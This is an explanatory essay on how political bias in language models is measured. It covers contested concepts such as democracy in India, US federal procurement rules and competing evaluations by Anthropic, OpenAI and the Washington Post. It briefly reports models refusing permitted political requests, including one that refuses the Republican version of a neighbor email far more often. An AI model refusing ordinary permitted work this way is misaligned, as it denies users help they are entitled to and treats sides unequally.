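# Measuring Political Even-Handedness in Language Models When the Categories Are Contested

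## What does it mean for a language model to be politically even-handed?

A language model is politically even-handed if it treats opposing political positions with the same engagement, quality and standards of evidence. Companies, researchers and governments try to measure this, mostly by giving a model political requests and scoring its replies. This requires categories such as "left", "balanced", "democracy" and "extremist", which people on different sides of politics define differently. For example, if a user asks a chatbot whether India is still a democracy, no short answer is plainly neutral.

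People who say India is a democracy rely on a thin definition, which requires only that parties compete for power in elections they can lose. They can point to the 2024 general election, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) lost its outright majority and had to govern with allies. People who say India is not a democracy usually rely on a thicker definition, which also requires a free press, independent courts and equal standing for minorities. Modi's critics argue that India has slipped badly on all of these, and some add that pressure on opposition parties has made the elections themselves unfair. Specialists who rate countries disagree as well. At least one widely used index puts India among the autocracies, while others still count it as a democracy.

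Both sides can object to the reply "views differ." The same chatbot would presumably answer the question with a plain yes for Norway and a plain no for North Korea, so declining to do either for India puts it in a doubtful middle group, and a BJP supporter can fairly object to that. A critic can object that the arrest of an opposition politician is an event, and that the reply treats it as a matter of opinion. A longer reply could name several definitions and apply each in turn. That is probably the best option, though somebody still has to choose which definitions to include and which to put first.

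Democracy is a contested concept, which means that people who use the word competently disagree about what it should mean. More facts about India would narrow the disagreement but not end it.

### Where the dispute enters a test

A test question can itself contain a contested concept. In November 2019 Evo Morales resigned as president of Bolivia after weeks of protest over a disputed election, and after the head of the armed forces publicly called on him to go. His supporters call this a coup, while his opponents call it a popular revolt against fraud. A tester who asks a model to explain the causes of the 2019 coup in Bolivia has already taken a side, and a model that questions the label may then be marked down as evasive. Questions that use "terrorist" or "far right" have the same problem.

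The dispute can also affect scoring, even when the question is worded neutrally. Suppose a tester asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and the model replies that most studies find small losses or none. A restaurant owner and a union organizer, asked to mark that reply as left, right or balanced, could mark it in opposite directions. A slant score has no fixed meaning unless the rater or rule is stated, so in what follows, slant means a lean toward one political side in a response, *as judged by that rater or rule*.

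The two problems need separate fixes, since rewording the Bolivian prompt doesn't change the marking scale, and choosing better markers doesn't make a loaded prompt neutral. The India question has both problems because the prompt contains the word "democracy" and the marker's own view of India will affect which replies they consider balanced.

### Equal treatment, accuracy and perceived fairness

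People who ask for an unbiased model often want different things. Some want it to treat opposing sides equally. If a BJP supporter asks for the best case that Indian democracy is healthy, and an opponent of the party asks for the best case that it is failing, both should get essays written with similar care and a similar amount of hedging. Testers check this by giving the model paired prompts, which are two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, and comparing the answers. The method is attractive because nobody needs to know which side is right.

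Accuracy is a separate aim, since two replies can match in tone and length while one is full of errors. To measure it, the tester checks each reply against facts, such as how many seats the BJP won or whether a given newspaper closed.

The remaining aim is for people on all sides to see the model as fair. Testers can measure this only by asking them, and the answers depend on the people asked as much as on the model.

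The 2020 US presidential election shows how equal treatment, accuracy and perceived fairness can conflict. Courts rejected the lawsuits that sought to overturn the result, and recounts in Georgia confirmed the result there. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that fraud decided the election and another asks for an essay arguing that it did not. If a model writes both with equal confidence, it treats the sides equally but misleads the first user. Adding corrections only to the first essay would make the model accurate, but it would then fail a strict test of equal treatment, and many voters who doubt the result would call it biased. No reply does well on all three aims, so a tester has to decide which one the score should measure.

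In that case, at least, the accurate answer is available. With India, the sides also dispute the standard of measurement, so they can agree on the seat count and still disagree about the word.

### Some vocabulary of measurement

An *evaluation* is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. In a school spelling test, for example, every pupil gets the same words and the teacher counts the correct ones. To evaluate a language model, testers send it a fixed list of prompts, store the replies and apply the scoring rule.

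Essays, unlike spelling tests, have no answer key, so someone has to read them and use judgment. In an evaluation, the *grader* does this for the model's replies. The grader may be a person, but it is now often a second language model, which can get through thousands of replies in the time a person needs for a few.

A *latent variable* is a quantity that people can't observe directly and infer from signs. For example, a teacher infers a pupil's ability in mathematics from answers to particular problems. How democratic a country is and how far a chatbot leans politically are also latent variables, so every published figure for either depends on some assumption about how the signs relate to the quantity.

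A measure is *reliable* if it gives consistent results, and *valid* if it measures what its users mean it to measure. A bathroom scale that adds three kilograms every time is reliable, but its readings are wrong. Reliability is weaker evidence of validity when measuring political slant than when measuring weight. For example, different graders would agree closely on how often a model refuses political requests, because refusals are easy to spot. But that count would be close to useless as a measure of slant, because a model may refuse everyone and have no lean at all, or never refuse and lean in every answer.

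### The US federal rules

These distinctions now matter commercially because the US government has made political neutrality a condition for selling it language models. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows agencies to buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate replies in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or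 can readily find out about them. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period can lose the contract and have to pay to decommission the system.

The administration bases its case on incidents. The order's opening section cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope in generated images, which is a failure of accuracy. It cites another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races, which is the kind of unequal treatment that paired prompts detect. In the last example, a model told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which is a value judgment, though one that few people would defend. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public. It says that a government buying models with public money is obliged to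 avoid those that sacrifice truthfulness to an ideological agenda. Trump was blunter, saying "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

All of this is a reasonable case for caring about the problem, but it helps less with measuring it, because the incidents were obvious enough to notice without an instrument. The only dogma the order names also belongs to one side, which is awkward in a rule about neutrality.

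The order contains no test or passing score, which seems partly deliberate. It directed the White House budget office to account for technical limitations, avoid "over-prescription", and let vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

That office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), repeats the two principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Every new contract for a language model must include terms on compliance, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. They must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of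 the model and its training, user guides and a channel for complaints. For some uses they may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo's only mention of political testing is in a parenthesis here, which gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a method. Two of the memo's headings contain the word "threshold", and both concern how much documentation to request. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance does not prohibit agencies from buying any particular model.

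Departments then wrote their own versions, which changed the principle. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, contains a model clause under which a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Trump's order restricts what developers intentionally encode, while the Energy clause covers how the system behaves, which a tester can at least observe. Contractors must run documented bias evaluations, with prompt-pair tests "where feasible", and re-verify compliance every year. The department can withhold payment if they fail to correct a problem. The letter doesn't specify how much paired answers may differ. It also doesn't rank its two principles, although they can conflict when, for example, a model disfavors a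 viewpoint by accurately rejecting the stolen-election claim.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, took longer and ended up requiring less. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued a final clause in the autumn, effective October 19. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final clause drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions, and must have it acknowledge uncertainty. They must also report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and it may suspend use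 of a model at any time. The wording Will quotes includes no named test or passing score for either power.

The Pentagon followed with a memo dated October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon memo makes compliance with the order and the OMB memo mandatory and supplies adaptable templates: a form for choosing which disclosures to demand, and wording for solicitations and contracts. As Harper describes them, the templates cover paperwork and enforcement and include no test or threshold.

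### What contractors objected to

Most of the objections concern the GSA drafts. In *GSA's New AI Clause*, the law firm Baker Botts argued that the distinction between "ideological content" and a legitimate safety measure is subjective, and that the March version gave no standard for making it. The firm also warned that a federal official might treat testing systems for demographic bias as prohibited ideology, even though some state laws increasingly require companies to do it.

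The June draft drew more than 75 comments. A contractors' association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, wrote that firms that only resell or host a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said the principles were infeasible to implement as drafted. It asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to use widely available evaluation methods in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Keeping tests secret stops vendors from tuning a model to pass them, but a vendor that fails a secret test cannot tell whether its model or the grader was politically biased.

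GSA accepted part of this. The final clause has the "reasonable efforts" standard, and an agency spokesperson said the revision clarified definitions and obligations. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded to the change with *‘Hallelujah’*, which became the title of Will (2026), and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the government should evaluate models for bias, but she objected to a phrase that remained in the clause because "ideological content could mean very different things to different people."

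The India question supports her point. A federal analyst might ask a model for a briefing on Indian trade policy and get a reply that describes India in passing as an "electoral autocracy". One official could flag that phrase as unsolicited ideological content, while another could flag "the world's largest democracy" in the same place. The clause gives neither official a rule for deciding. Its wording may change, because GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, and M-26-04 lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

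## What do today's tests measure, and why do their results differ?

The federal rules name no test, so vendors and agencies have to choose among tests that companies, academics and journalists have built. These tests give very different results for similar products. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 89% for even-handedness. Seven months later, Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), in the Washington Post, reported that GPT-5.5, a later version, answered 80% of political questions with only left-leaning arguments. Both results can be right because the tests measured different things. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told each model which side to argue and compared the quality of the answers, while the Post asked open questions and recorded which side's arguments each model gave.

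### Political questionnaires

The first tests were political quizzes written for people. The best known is the Political Compass, a website where users agree or disagree with statements and are placed on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that early in 2023 researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Later that year a team from two American universities and a Chinese one placed 14 models on the compass. According to *AI language models are rife with political biases* (2023), OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most left-wing and libertarian, and Meta's LaLMA was the most right-wing and authoritarian. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes later quizzes given to seven chatbots. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had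 changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

A quiz treats the middle of its scale as neutral, though its writers decide where that middle lies through the statements they choose. A model can score in the middle by being moderate on everything or by mixing far-left and far-right answers. When a model must agree or disagree with a statement such as "India is still a democracy", its answer also depends on the definition of democracy it uses, which the score does not record.

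In the most damaging criticism of forced-choice tests, Röttger and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model's answers do not predict its open-ended ones. A model that has to pick "agree" or "disagree" may take a different position, or none, when it can answer freely, and few users require a chatbot to choose from fixed options. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) similarly objects that multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of everyday use.

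The two kinds of test can give conflicting results about whether models are improving. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reported that the compass places GPT-5.6 further left than any other current model and the much older GPT-4o among the most moderate. OpenAI, using free answers, found GPT-5 less biased than GPT-4o. These results don't directly contradict each other, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 are different models, but they are a reason not to treat a compass position as a forecast of what users will see.

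### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic has tested its models with paired prompts since February 2025, at first by hand. The automated version it published that November covers 150 topics, mostly from current US politics, such as abortion and police reform. Each topic has two opposing positions, which the testers put into nine types of task, making 1,350 pairs of prompts. Some prompts ask for a persuasive essay, while others ask for a funny story, research that supports the position, or the model's own opinion.

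The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers in a pair and assigns a probability to each of three options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes to the test, a pair passes if "similarly helpful" gets a probability above 0.5. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

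A score of 95% means that about one pair in twenty failed. It doesn't show which side got the better answers. A model that favored Democrats in all 68 of its failed pairs would score the same as one that favored each party in 34, even though the second has no overall slant. The score also doesn't reflect the size of each difference, so a slightly weaker essay and a flat refusal can count the same.

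What "helpful" means depends on the task. The grader compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness; stories on creativity, execution and how engaging they are; and explanations and advice on comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy. The criteria for arguments mention reputable statistics but not accuracy. On a pair like the two essays about the 2020 election, an honest model would probably fail because it would lack statistics for the fraud essay, while a model that made them up might pass.

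Anthropic ran the test on six models, though not all in the same configuration:

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No | Lowest setting |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes | On |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes | Off |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No | Low |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes | – |

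Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret, because Claude ran with a system prompt that included instructions on political balance and GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the result. However, Gemini came first, also without a system prompt.

The test also produces two other scores, which Anthropic reports separately. One is the refusal score, which was 9% for Llama 4, 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero for Grok 4. Refusals can't explain all of Llama 4's failures. It failed 34% of pairs, and refusals could affect at most 18%, even if each fell in a different pair. In at least 16% of pairs, it must have answered both requests but answered one better.

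The remaining score, for opposing perspectives, is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side. Opus 4.1 scored 46%, Sonnet 4.5 35%, Grok 4 34% and Llama 4 31%. (Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it eleven days later.) The company presents a high figure as a good sign, but the scale is ambiguous. The grader marks each answer from 1, a direct and confident argument, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out. The published figure counts answers that the grader would probably mark 4 or 5, so it can include answers that would not satisfy someone who asked for a persuasive essay.

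### How far the graders agree

To check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers, using 250 prompts for each model. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of the even-handedness judgments and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

The figures for the models look better than they are, because most pairs pass. Suppose two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random without reading them. They would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, and so agree on 82%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

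κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With 92% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or a little over half. Anthropic reports 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between the two Claude models. The notes make the same point about unbalanced classes and recommend the human figure as the better comparison. That is reasonable, but the human exercise was only similar, and models that agree with each other more than people do may also make the same mistakes as each other.

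Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave each model. Scores from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals, and scores from the two Claude graders had correlations of 0.89 or higher on all three. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because they presumably rest on six models, and Llama 4 was so far below the others on even-handedness that any two graders that scored it much lower would correlate highly on that measure.

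Llama 4 was also the model whose even-handedness GPT-5 and Claude disagreed about most. Anthropic's staff read the disputed answers and found, according to the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user asked. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude failed such pairs. If a model wrote a full essay on why Indian democracy is failing but answered the request for the opposite essay by saying that the issue is complex and people see it differently, GPT-5 might call that even-handed, but a BJP supporter would not. Both graders had the same written instructions, so they disagreed about what the instructions mean.

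The share of hedged answers was even more sensitive to the grader. GPT-5 does not provide its probabilities, so Anthropic adjusted Claude's cutoff until the two graders' marks were comparable. A cutoff of 0.5 worked well enough for even-handedness and refusals, but the best match for opposing perspectives, the measure of hedging, was 0.1. GPT-5 therefore tended to label answers as hedged even when Claude gave that label a fairly low probability. The figures of 46% and 35% would presumably have been much higher with GPT-5 as the grader.

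Anthropic acknowledges that its test focuses on US politics, evaluates only single answers to short prompts, and weights all topics equally, whether or not voters care about them. It also says that scores can vary between runs by more than the confidence intervals suggest, and that very different measures of bias might give quite different results.

### Newer Claude models

Recent Claude models score close to the top of this scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released that September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 94.9%. On 1,350 pairs, this means failures fell from about 69 to about 23. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

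The improvement came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. A test with only analytical questions might have shown no improvement. With the Claude.ai system prompt, which has a clause on even-handedness, Fable 5.1 did about as well as other recent Claude models, so the gain mainly matters to developers who use the model without that prompt. Anthropic also sometimes revises the evaluation, which changes older models' scores, so 98.3% can't safely be compared with the 95% that Opus 4.1 received in 2025.

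Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site whose work deserves some caution, also ran a small test with graders from outside Anthropic. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed each of them on 35. With so few pairs, the uncertainty intervals stretch from 82% to 100%, which is too wide to confirm a score of 99%, but the results make a large imbalance on those prompts unlikely.

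The same exercise shows why repeated runs matter. When asked to write an email to a neighbor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version of the request in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. If those are its true rates, a tester who tried each version once would miss the difference about a third of the time, because the model would refuse both or comply with both.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

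OpenAI scores each answer on its own instead of comparing it with the answer to an opposing request. OpenAI says the test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, taken from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one starts with "Our country is being invaded". The neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests.

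The grader is GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- amplifying the slant of the user's question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI wrote reference answers to develop the rubric and check the grader. These answers follow its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave.

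OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The models' usual faults were stating personal opinions, covering only one side and amplifying the user's language. They rarely refused to answer. Even the reference answers scored above zero, so part of each model's score reflects the strictness of the rubric.

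In this test, an answer is even-handed if it complies with the Model Spec. That is useful for OpenAI to measure, but it can't show whether the Model Spec itself is neutral. For instance, the item on one-sided coverage applies only where there are multiple "legitimate viewpoints", and graders with different views of India would disagree about whether that question has more than one.

The item also does not apply when the user has asked for one side. That excludes most of what Anthropic tests, since a requested persuasive essay is supposed to be one-sided. The two companies' tests therefore overlap less than their titles suggest, and a model could do well on either one and badly on the other.

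OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The denominator includes non-political responses such as recipes and computer code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the proportion for ChatGPT were similar, OpenAI's figure would mean that less than 0.2% of political responses show signs of bias. That is still low, but it depends on the same grader and definition of bias as the main test.

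### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

The Post took its questions from a Dartmouth and Stanford study that had asked 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of chatbot answers, but it had a reporter do the judging. The reporter looked in each answer for phrases that supported left-leaning or right-leaning positions and recorded whether the answer contained one side or both. The Post also put each question to each model five times and had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, sort those answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. Agreement that high isn't surprising, because it is easy to see whether a short answer contains an argument for a given side. It is harder to decide which positions belong to which side, and the 98% agreement is little evidence that this was done correctly.

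The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model from the right-wing social network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so each answer would move a model's score by more than three points.

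Here an answer counts as even-handed if it contains arguments from both sides, however good or bad they are. This can produce odd results. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favor, which counted as balance. But conquest is probably not a position most Republicans would recognize as their own, and a model that rejects it has not obviously taken the Democratic side.

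All three large companies that responded objected to the findings. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce them, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products. They had a point about the Post's instructions, which told every model to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, and without giving "the essay" a title. Thirty words is enough to mention two sides. For example, a model could write that India holds elections the ruling party can lose, so many call it a democracy, while critics cite pressure on courts, press and minorities and call it an autocracy. But that leaves no room for evidence or definitions, and a model that gives its main conclusion first will often run out of space before it reaches the other side.

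### How much the instructions and questions matter

The LessWrong essay tested this directly. Its writer repeated the Post's experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and then removed the constraints in stages, with these shares of left-only answers:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeat with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
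| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the word limit made most of the difference for Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.5, removing it lowered the left-only share by about 18 points, and removing the other instructions lowered the share by another 28. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* gives the reading level as the expected cause, but follow-up experiments pointed to the sentence about the title. That sentence contains the word "essay", which may lead a model to argue for one side. The differences between individual sentences were within the margin of error, so this is only a plausible guess.

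Removing the fringe questions is a different kind of change because it alters what the test covers. The writer kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This rule sensibly excludes questions about military conquest, but it is also a decision about which disputes count, and a different cutoff would have given a different percentage. The drop from 80% to 34% is stronger evidence against the Post's method because the questions stayed the same.

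### One set of answers, several definitions

The essay gives its most useful result less attention than the fall to 15.8%. The writer had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rescore the answers that remained after all these changes, 95 for each model, by stricter rules. Under the Post's rule, 15.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were one-sided to the left. But 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left-leaning arguments, and 67.4% were left of center when the graders weighed the evidence, framing and conclusion together. Most of those were moderately left, and only 10.5% of all answers were solidly left. None of Opus 4.8's answers were one-sided to the left, 29.5% showed some leftward preference, and 81.1% endorsed neither side.

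So the same answers can accurately be reported as showing that a model is fairly balanced or that it leans left most of the time. Another of the essay's readers pointed out that a chatbot would pass the Post's test if it always mentioned both sides and always ended by recommending the left-wing policy. It might also pass Anthropic's test, because the model doesn't have to choose a side when users request a particular one.

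The graders' strictness varied here too. Fable 5 agreed with 84.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial judgments, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 93.8% of Fable 5's. Most disputes were over answers that discussed right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence, which Fable 5 tended to count as "both". In Anthropic's check on Llama 4, Claude had been stricter than GPT-5. Strictness evidently depends on the model version and the rubric, so a tester can't assume that one company's models are always stricter.

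Some of the difference between models is still probably real. Anthropic's 2025 test and the Post's 2026 test used different prompts, graders, definitions and model versions, but among the four companies included in both, Google came first and OpenAI last each time. Google's lead in Anthropic's test was too small to mean much. OpenAI's last place is better supported, because it was clearly behind in both tests and GPT-5.5 also leaned further left than Opus 4.8 in every version of the LessWrong experiment.

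Findings about one version of a model can quickly become outdated. In mid-April 2023, Brookings confirmed that ChatGPT would write a poem about President Biden but not one about former President Trump. By early May, ChatGPT would write both.

### Test prompts and ordinary requests

Each test also covers requests that may be rare in practice. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day, and that most people with election questions wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood on an issue. In a sample of 250,000 US conversations from an earlier week, Anthropic found that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. These requests were more common for judicial races and ballot measures, where voters often have little other information to guide them.

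Paired essays are a poor match for such questions, because somebody who asks where a candidate stands on immigration hasn't picked a side for the model to argue. The Post's open questions are closer in form, but they limit replies to 30 words, which hardly anyone does in practice. OpenAI's neutral questions are probably the closest, and its models showed the least bias on them. A user who asks whether India is still a democracy also wants information. A useful test of the reply would need to examine which facts the model selects and which definition of democracy it applies, and counting arguments or comparing two essays doesn't do that.

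## How do political scientists classify regimes when they disagree about democracy?

Political scientists who rate countries must first choose a definition of democracy, and they have never agreed on one. Each project picks a definition, publishes it and measures countries against it. Other researchers can check the scores, but the projects still disagree about India, mainly because their definitions differ. A well-known argument in philosophy suggests that further debate will not produce a single definition.

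### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, asked why people keep arguing about words such as "art" and "democracy" after they notice that they use them differently. Two people who disagree about whether bats are alive will usually stop once they discover that one of them means baseball bats. But when people disagree about democracy, each side keeps insisting that its own use is the proper one. Gallie held that no argument can settle such disputes, but that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" still sustain them. He called the concepts in dispute essentially contested.

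Gallie's model was an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points and no referees. The champions are the side that plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, and each team's fans call it the champions and try to win over the rest. They all care about the same game, but it has no rule for weighing speed against direction.

Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind and thought that democracy came close to meeting them:

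1. The word expresses approval. Gallie noted that "Is it democratic?" had become the main question about any major policy, apart from efficiency and security.
2. The thing it praises has several parts.
3. People can rank those parts differently without contradicting themselves. For democracy, Gallie listed the majority's power to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of all citizens to reach political office, and continuous participation by citizens in political life.
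4. The standard shifts with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict. In the nineteenth century, for example, people commonly described countries as democracies although women there could not vote.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some grasp of their reasons.
6. All sides trace their use to a shared model, which Gallie called an exemplar. For democracy, this is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, including the French Revolution.
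7. Competition between the rival uses plausibly helps that tradition to develop. Gallie was least sure of this one, and asked whether the quarrel over democracy might instead inflame conflicts between nations.

The argument about India fits this pattern. Modi's supporters and critics rank the parts of democracy differently, but both appeal to the independence movement and the 1950 constitution.

Gallie did not think that competitive elections were essential to democracy. He imagined a highly equal and participatory society whose government responded to public opinion without rival parties, and he called the Western belief that this could not be democracy "confused". Most researchers who now rate countries disagree with him. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, cites his article for the point that democracy has no agreed meaning. But Coppedge,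 Gerring and colleagues (2026) also write in *V-Dem Methodology v16* that they would not call a regime without elections democratic "in any sense". Researchers have therefore settled part of the dispute before they score any country, and they reject a one-party state's claim to be a democracy.

### Real disputes and confused ones

People who define "democracy" differently still share one concept if they are trying to continue the same tradition. Someone could object that the word just names two concepts. If some people mean a government that voters can remove and others mean one that also protects a free press, they could use two words and stop disagreeing. Gallie raised this objection himself and admitted that his first five conditions don't answer it. He added the shared exemplar and the benefits of competition to answer it.

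The exemplar is the weakest part of the account. The philosopher Ernest Gellner objected that it tacitly assumes an uncontested version of the concept, which the theory was supposed to do without. If the exemplar is instead as vague as the French Revolution, it is hard to see how it unifies the concept. Steven Lukes's work on power suggests relying instead on several clear cases that everyone accepts. For democracy, Norway and North Korea can serve as these cases. People who disagree about India nearly all agree about those two, which is good evidence that they are applying the same concept to a hard case.

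Other critics worry that if no use of a word is the correct one, any use is as good as any other. Gallie replied that people can have good reasons to change their minds even when those reasons wouldn't convince everybody. For example, a man who defines democracy purely by elections might learn that a government used friendly judges to jail its main rivals before a vote. He would then have a reason, by his own standard, to care about independent courts. Someone who never cared about elections would not have that reason, but the man's change of mind would still be rational.

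Using two words sometimes helps. The political scientist Robert Dahl kept "democracy" for an ideal in which government responds fully to all its citizens, and used "polyarchy" for real countries with contested elections and broad political rights. Many researchers found this useful, but it did little for the public argument, because "democracy" is the term of praise and governments still care whether they count as democracies.

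Part of the disagreement about India is therefore probably confusion that stating a definition would clear up. The rest is about what "democracy" should mean. Researchers can't wait for that dispute to end, so they choose a definition that suits their purpose and accept that others will choose differently.

### Four levels of measurement

In a 2001 article, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described how researchers get from a disputed word to a number. They distinguished four levels, which apply to chatbots as well as to countries:

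| Level | Democracy | Political bias in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "democracy" | Everything people mean by "political bias" |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, such as "parties compete in elections they can lose" | One explicit definition, such as "opposing requests get unequally helpful answers" |
| Indicators | Whether a ruling party has lost an election and left office | A grader's comparison of paired essays |
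| Scores | India: yes | 5% of pairs fail |

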